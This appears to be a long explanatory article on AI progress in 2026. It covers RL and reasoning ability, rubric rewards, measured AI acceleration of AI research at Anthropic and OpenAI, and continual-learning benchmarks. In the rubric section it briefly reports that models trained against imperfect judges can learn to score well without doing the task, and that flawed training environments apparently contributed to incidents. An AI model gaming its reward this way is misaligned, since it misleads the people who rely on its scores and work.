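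Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of their maths tests. They also compared how an RL-trained model and its base model approached 240 questions, with 16 responses to each. The average number of distinct strategies per question was 3.24 for the base model and 2.66 for the RL-trained model.

But solving a problem once in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of ability if the answer is easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large $k$.

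In other experiments, RL-trained models outperformed their base models at every $k$. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide mixture of reasoning tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Cheng and colleagues found a milder result on BoxNet, a planning puzzle their base model rarely solved. RL raised the success rate in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

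*DELTA-Code* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested RL on families of programming problems that the model never solved in any sampled attempt, so pass-or-fail scoring gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and only later required complete solutions. After a long stretch with almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is the strongest evidence that RL can build a skill the model effectively lacked, though it required a carefully designed series of rewards.

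Strategies are harder to count than solved problems. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is much faster. However, a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, so many of these strategies may have been rare rather than new.

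Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that pass@k can rise or fall even if RL only changes how often a model uses each of a fixed set of strategies. At large $k$, pass@k depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in $k$ attempts, so it rises or falls depending on whether RL makes the rare strategies that solve them more or less common. Pass@k alone therefore can't settle the dispute.

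The distinction is also less clear in extreme cases. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof that it would produce once in a billion years. Making that proof likely is, for practical purposes, a new ability. On present evidence, short RL runs mostly make a model more reliable, while long runs on well-chosen problems can do more. The models in these experiments had at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Frontier labs train much larger models for much longer, so their results are more likely to resemble those of the long runs.

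### Tasks without an answer key

The oldest way to train a model on work that no program can check, such as a legal memo or a treatment plan, is to have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which they prefer. This made chatbots more pleasant to use, but a preference for one essay over another doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected essay.

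A newer approach breaks the judgement into a rubric. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might ask whether the answer recommends urgent care, asks about other symptoms and avoids naming a diagnosis too early. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Rubrics also help when every attempt in a group fails. Eight poor answers might score 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, so their advantages are not all zero and the model can learn from the best of them.

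Gunjal and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with doctors' rubrics, their best method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark from a judge model. Because the test also used rubrics, some of that gain may come from the model learning to write answers that suit rubrics.

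In 2025, the Chinese lab Moonshot went further with Kimi K2, which compared its own answers using rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the model's judging with results from verifiable tasks, hoping that better judgement on those would carry over to tasks that can't be verified.

Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case, because a proof can reach the right result through faulty steps. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs, using marks from human experts, and then used its grades as the score in RL for a model that writes proofs. The grader could correctly give a bad proof a low mark but cite a fault that wasn't there, so DeepSeek added a check that the reported faults were real. The system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But mathematicians agree closely on what counts as a valid proof, and experts on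 management or foreign policy would give a grader much less consistent marks to learn from.

A model trained against any imperfect judge, not only a rubric, may learn to score well without doing the task well. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Labs need these judges mainly because skill gained on checkable tasks has so far carried over unevenly to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its abilities in general. RL did cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on worked examples, which damaged a broad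 range of Gemma's other abilities.

Their explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers, and the new preferences spread to tasks that the model represents similarly to the training problems. This helps if the favoured strategies work on those tasks, and hurts if the tasks need a strategy that training suppressed, so similarity alone isn't enough to predict a benefit. The frontier labs train on far more varied tasks, which probably makes transfer better than in these experiments. Even so, a lab that wants its models to give better legal advice will probably have to build good graders for that advice.

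## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Building graders, choosing training text and watching long training runs all take skilled work, and labs now hand a growing share of it to the models. If that speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and can take on more of the work. Amodei thinks this loop is the main reason AI has advanced so quickly since the summer of 2026. Two sets of measurements from late 2026 help test his claim: METR's study of Anthropic, and OpenAI's records of how its researchers use agents.

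### A race against harder problems

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The loop accelerates only if models get better at research faster than research gets harder. Economists measure this with $r$, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing power.

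Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling needs total effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | If the first takes 6 months, the next three take |
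|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24 and 48 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months |
| 1 | the same | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months |

If $r$ is above 1, progress keeps speeding up until it runs into some other limit, and if $r$ is below 1, progress slows down even though the AI researchers keep improving. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of Forethought put $r$ for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. That range is too wide to tell us whether progress would speed up or slow down.

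The formula is also a simplification, because people still do much of the research and labs keep adding chips and staff. As AI takes over more of the work, that alone can speed up progress for a while, even if $r$ is below 1. So even a well-measured acceleration today doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself.

### Ten times faster at part of the job

AI speeds up some research work far more than the rest. Take a researcher who spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 16 on reading, meetings and deciding what to try. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 2.4 + 16 = 18.4 hours, and the whole job is only about 2.2 times faster. In general, speeding up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ gives an overall speed-up of

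$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Even if coding were instant, this researcher would work only 2.5 times as fast overall. If 90% of the job went ten times as fast, the overall speedup would be 5.3 times. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's time and becoming the bottlenecks.

Researchers can reduce the effect by changing how they work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the increase implies for research output, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Every model he tried gave more than a twofold speed-up from coding agents alone. As a rough illustration, suppose coding and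 everything else matter equally, and output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then gives $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times the research. Kwa says these estimates are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

A comment on Kwa's note shows that much depends on whether extra code can replace other work. If the non-coding half of the job were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would never write more than twice as much code, because any more would be useless. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so either extra code can partly replace other work or much of it has little value, and probably both are true. For example, a team that can't tell which of three designs is best can now build all three, compare them and discard two.

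### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Code counts measure activity, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at whether the models were improving faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from the inside from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

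Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main publishable evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

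When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Adding models can change Anthropic's scores because this kind of index estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.4 the better estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would favour 1.9.

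Epoch AI's public scores are a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. By those scores, Anthropic's best model improved about 1.7 times as fast between September 2025 and June 2026 as before. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate could be too high. But Anthropic's earlier rate of 13 points a year was close to the industry's overall rate, so the start doesn't look especially slow.

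There is also some doubt about whether Anthropic's progress sped up or just jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a forecast that treated the jump as part of the slope would overestimate the next year's progress.

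METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If growth rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. If growth rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

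Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That may well be true, and evidence that the feedback loop is strong could help them in the same way. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

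How far to rely on it depends partly on METR's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all of this and criticised the redactions, while noting that it could lose access in future for doing so. This makes it unlikely that METR slanted its conclusions to please the company.

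### Anthropic's estimate in August

In its public risk report three months earlier, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its models were becoming too capable for its most concrete tests.

The private version of the same report was less clear-cut. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

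The number hardly changed between August and November. Anthropic's public statement was correct if METR is right that AI explains about 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

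METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When estimates are this uncertain, a rule that depends on whether a figure is 1.9 or 2.1 leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

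### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra argues that this is compatible with models improving only twice as fast.

Capability depends on training compute and better methods, and only the better methods come from research. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from 2 to 4 while compute still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times for this step.

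Finding better methods takes people's work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work. Tripling the rate then takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much work, and doubling it takes 4 times as much.

Cotra adds that keeping progress at double speed takes more and more help from AI, because researchers use up the easy ideas twice as quickly while the company still hires at roughly the old rate. Cotra thinks that after several months this help may amount to about 10 times the work the staff could do alone, though the figure could easily be much higher or lower.

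The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI alone brought overall progress to 1.7 times its old rate, the same steps without the last one give 5.8 times the work. Starting from 1.3 gives 2.6 times, which is about what one would expect for coding agents from Kwa's reasoning.

Agreement with the polls' 12-fold figure is weak support. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was not very informative, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their effect.

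Such trials are also becoming hard to run. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were leaving some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial would underestimate its effect.

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with partial automation. A researcher's whole job can go ten times faster only if no more than a tenth of the work still goes at its old speed. People at Anthropic would have to read, think and decide much faster, as well as code faster. Some of this is happening. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life".

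If faster research keeps producing even faster research, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is one of the findings outsiders would most like to examine. The extrapolation also depends on agents taking over the parts of research they are now worst at. Still, recent forecasts have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

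### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's two reports are more useful for seeing which research tasks agents can do. In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In its November report, OpenAI put this at $2,400 a day, which would come to around $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

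These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but they don't measure how much the agents achieve. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full agent-day to the total.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI. These run from deciding what to work on, through design, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments had fewer people come, and one team stopped holding them.

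To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI had a model review researchers' sessions and judge whether the agent had completed the task and how long it would have taken a person. The September analysis left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. For October, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

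The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the models weren't all given the same tasks, unlike on a fixed benchmark. As researchers come to trust agents more, they probably delegate harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn to avoid asking for things that agents do badly, which would exaggerate it. Leaving out unclear outcomes could raise the success rate too, since a good result is often easier to recognise than an abandoned one. The large gap between monitoring and inference code is more reliable than the exact percentages, because a bias could only produce that gap by affecting one kind of work much more than the other.

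Agents can also be useful on tasks they can't finish alone. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a four-hour task still saves most of an afternoon. Most of the agents' successes on four- to eight-hour tasks involved this kind of help. But someone has to notice when an agent has gone wrong, which limits how many agents one person can supervise.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses these figures to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real research. He compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside the labs with the length that METR's trend implies for models with the same ECI scores. The length implied by METR's trend is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The figures from the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times the labs'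 figures.

Two ordinary features of office work could explain most of the ratio of 33. One is familiarity with the task. METR times newcomers, and on METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own experienced staff would need. The same work could then count as a ten-hour task on METR's scale and a one-hour task on OpenAI's.

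Measuring the horizon at 80% success also widens the gap. On METR's original tasks, models' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons. If 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions were unclear or the agent lacked permission to use a file, the agent must succeed at 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, it can do that only for tasks about a 25th as long as those it completes half the time, so the unavoidable failures cut its 80% horizon by a factor of five.

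The contrast is much smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's 46% on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of around two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured for public models. Naam's METR figures are also estimates from ECI scores, not measurements of the models.

Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This claim matters more, since a constant gap would only delay the forecasts. If the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, as METR finds, the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length would mean that the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 in seven months, doubling about every four months. That is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. The two results can both be right if agents are quickly getting better at long tasks but still fail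 a persistent share of tasks of every length.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of a researcher's work, but it is weaker evidence that METR's trend is wrong. The causes of the gap matter little to anyone deciding how much of a job to automate, because unclear instructions and missing context are part of the job.

### Faster engineering and new ideas

Better success rates would not answer the sceptics' deeper objection that much of what agents speed up is engineering, while the largest advances in AI have come from inventions. Naam (2026) makes this objection as part of a case against rapid self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argued in *Brakes on an Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that much progress comes from painstaking work on data, which he doesn't expect AI to automate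 easily.

The evidence from inside the labs partly supports them. Agents do little of OpenAI's high-level planning, and in Epoch AI's tests models did much worse than human researchers at inventing a training method.

But faster engineering can produce more discoveries even if nobody has better ideas. Suppose a researcher tests one idea a week and one in 20 works. That gives two or three discoveries a year. If agents let the same researcher test five ideas a week, the total rises to 12 or 13. Lambert's point about data can also support the opposite conclusion. Patel and Han found that better text had improved pretraining more than better recipes had, and filtering text suits agents fairly well because the experiments are quick and the results are measurable.

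Computing power then limits how many of those experiments can be run. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase wasn't all due to agents. Small experiments also miss some of the most valuable methods, whose benefits appear only at large scale.

A new type of network might be no more efficient than the old one in a training run of $10^{20}$ calculations, but double its relative efficiency with every hundredfold increase in compute. At $10^{26}$ calculations, it would need an eighth of the compute for the same result. An agent could run thousands of tests at $10^{20}$ without detecting this advantage. A single test at $10^{24}$, where the new network would be four times as efficient, takes as much compute as 10,000 of the small ones.

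This seems to have happened with the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. This also matters for the returns condition. If methods improved so quickly partly because labs kept training larger models, estimates of $r$ based on that period will be too high for a lab whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

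In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown about as fast as the labs' total compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments a lab can run has not risen much. Yet methods kept improving. He also expects very capable AIs to learn more from small experiments than human researchers do.

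In the invented example, runs at $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ calculations would show advantages of 1, 1.4 and 2. A careful researcher would see the pattern, and the three runs together would use about 1% of the computation of one run at $10^{24}$. Researchers would miss the method only if its advantage didn't appear until the runs were very large. Some methods do behave like that, including the reinforcement learning methods whose short runs misled Khatri and colleagues.

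Davidson's argument from history is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the most important case, in which training runs stop growing. Labs may not have run many more full-size experiments, but each one was far larger than the last, and that growth revealed the value of the transformer. If a shortage of electricity or money stopped that growth, agents could still improve data, graders and reinforcement learning on models of the current size, but they would have much more trouble finding another architecture as valuable as the transformer.

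## Learning after training ends

OpenAI's researchers had to help with most of the longer tasks that their agents completed. A new colleague given that much help would need less each month, but an agent starts its next session with the same weights. Continual learning would let it keep what it had been taught. In mid-2026, tests still found very little sign of this. By autumn, some models had begun to improve with practice, although their weights stayed fixed.

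### One correction, Monday and Friday

Suppose an agent processes expense claims for a small company. On Monday it sends a $700 travel claim to the head of department, and an accountant tells it that claims above $500 go to the finance director. The agent gets the next three large claims right because the accountant's message is still in its context. On Friday a new session starts without that message, and the agent sends a $900 claim to the head of department.

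*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark of professional work, gives a formula that covers both the agent and a learner that would have remembered:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is whatever the harness stores outside them, $e$ is the new experience, and $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into an update. On Monday, $e$ is the accountant's message. The weights $\theta$ are fixed, so the correction can survive only in $s$. If the harness saves nothing, the agent on Friday is identical to the one that started on Monday morning.

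The agent can get Friday's claim right if the harness saves a note and the agent loads and applies it. An employee who has handled twenty such claims no longer looks up the rule, and may guess that a large purchase order needs the director's signature too.

### A board game with ten tries

Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test whether models can improve through practice and note-taking, and reported the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The models play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. They are unlikely to have memorised the game because it is obscure. The benchmark uses only the opening part, which has 21 objectives and takes a person 2 to 4 hours.

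Each model played the game 10 or 30 times in a row, with the rulebook, a card database, a map and the ability to keep notes. It was told that only the last 20% of its playthroughs would count, so it could use the earlier ones to experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player completes.

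Most of their mistakes involved "fatigue". Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left them fewer than 8 rounds a day. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck could score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So they had trouble using good strategies as well as discovering them, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

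Within months, however, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's update of 7 October. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip most of the tactics that the benchmark is meant to measure.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also describes a better way to measure learning. A model's learning score is its best result in two final playthroughs after eight practice ones, minus its best result when it gets only two playthroughs and knows both count. This removes the advantage of starting out stronger. In July the scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3.

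Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou does not list Opus 5.5, so that model's 5-objective gain may not have held up in other settings.

Epoch AI recruited 15 people for the human comparison, and 13 finished. It compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. Participants knew the first two would not count, which may have exaggerated how much they learned. If so, the models are even closer to people than they appear.

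These results also depend on the harness. When the context gets full, the harness replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. In a game with 21 objectives, that is a change of 2.5 to 2.8 objectives, as large as many of the learning scores.

Still, going from no objectives to several in about three months is fast progress. The weights didn't change during play, so everything a model learned was in its notes and summaries. Ten playthroughs would take a person about a week of full-time work, which is roughly the time between the accountant's correction and the agent's next chance to use it. An office is harder in other ways, because it has no rulebook or weekly score.

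### Tests closer to office work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning in six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and database questions. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong.

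They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible. If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system tested managed 25.4%, so experience closed only about a quarter of the gap between its starting level and a perfect score. A common failure was that agents kept believing something wrong they had concluded early on, even after feedback that contradicted it. If the company in the example raised its limit to $1,000, such an agent might go on applying the old one.

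*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures do not necessarily show poor learning, because each failure also locks the levels above it. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of all levels and complete all five in about 24% of the tasks. The system could therefore have achieved its results without getting better or worse from one level to the next. Whether that is good or bad depends on how much harder the later levels are. The gain measure is more informative because it compares each system with itself.

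### Why training on new things damages old ones

The obvious remedy is to train the weights on Monday's correction, but this can damage what the model already learned. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to single-digit numbers, then trained it to add 2. After one round of the new problems, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. This loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new material is called catastrophic forgetting.

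A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a travel claim and $x_2$ be 1 for a claim above $500, and let the output be

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where 1 means "send to the director" and 0 means "send to the head of department". Both weights start at 0, so the network correctly sends small travel claims to the head of department. Monday's claim has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and should give 1. Both inputs are active, so the training program raises both weights equally, until each is 0.5. Monday's claim now gives 1, as it should. But a small travel claim gives 0.5, halfway to the director, though the network used to get it right.

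Weights of 0 and 1 would handle both claims correctly, but training on Monday's claim alone can't find those weights, because that example doesn't show which of the two features mattered. The same problem occurs on a far larger scale in a language model, where the weights that encode one office's procedure also help encode many other things.

Researchers have two classic ways to limit the damage. One is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the small network, including a few small travel claims would push the weights towards 0 and 1. The other, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used in 2017, is to estimate how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalise changes to the important ones. Small travel claims depend only on $w_1$, so the penalty would hold $w_1$ near 0 and the network would learn by changing $w_2$. But if the penalty protects every weight, the network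 can't learn anything new.

A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, its output and its gradient are always zero. The training program uses the gradient to change the unit's weights, so the unit stays stuck at zero. Weights can also grow so large that each training step barely changes them, and units can become nearly identical to one another.

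Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, measured the effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, in each of which it had to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which can learn only very simple distinctions. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning them.

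### Keeping the text

**Longer contexts and notes** avoid both problems because they do not change the model's weights. The harness either keeps the whole conversation or has the model write down what matters. A person who reads for eight hours at 250 words a minute reads about 160,000 tokens, so a million-token context holds roughly six days of reading, which covers a working week but not a year in a job.

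The main demand is on memory. In every layer, the model stores numbers for each earlier token to use when processing later ones. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, these numbers take up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model's weights take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. Newer designs compress the stored numbers, but each user still needs a separate set.

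In *Continual Learning Bench*, keeping the full history in context worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% this way, and 18.2% when it had to maintain a notepad instead. ACE, a system that updates a playbook after each problem, gained 8.6%, though it came first in a separate ranking by cost, at $62.80 a run. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones take better notes.

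OpenAI explains that repeated summaries can drop details such as why a fix failed, so in Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra keeps notes across context windows and can search the earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played a set of unfamiliar games. It chose which notes to carry forward and invented a compact code for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were unusually precise.

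Notes don't prevent every kind of forgetting. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* kept models' weights fixed but gave the agents more and more tools, skills and specialist helper agents. Some agents then failed at tasks they had solved before, with a drop of 34.7% in the worst case. An office agent with 200 saved procedures could likewise pick the wrong one.

**Retrieval** lets a model use a large store of text without loading all of it. The harness converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and does the same with each new request. It then loads only the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Storage costs little, and the context stays short. In 2022 DeepMind's RETRO, which could search a database of 2 trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters.

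RETRO shows that retrieval is good at supplying facts, but lessons from experience are harder to look up. On Friday the request may read only "please process the attached", which doesn't closely resemble a note about the finance director, so retrieval may miss the note. Asawa and colleagues found that dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping the full history. One of these systems, Mem0, extracts memories and loads the ten most relevant.

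### Changing the weights

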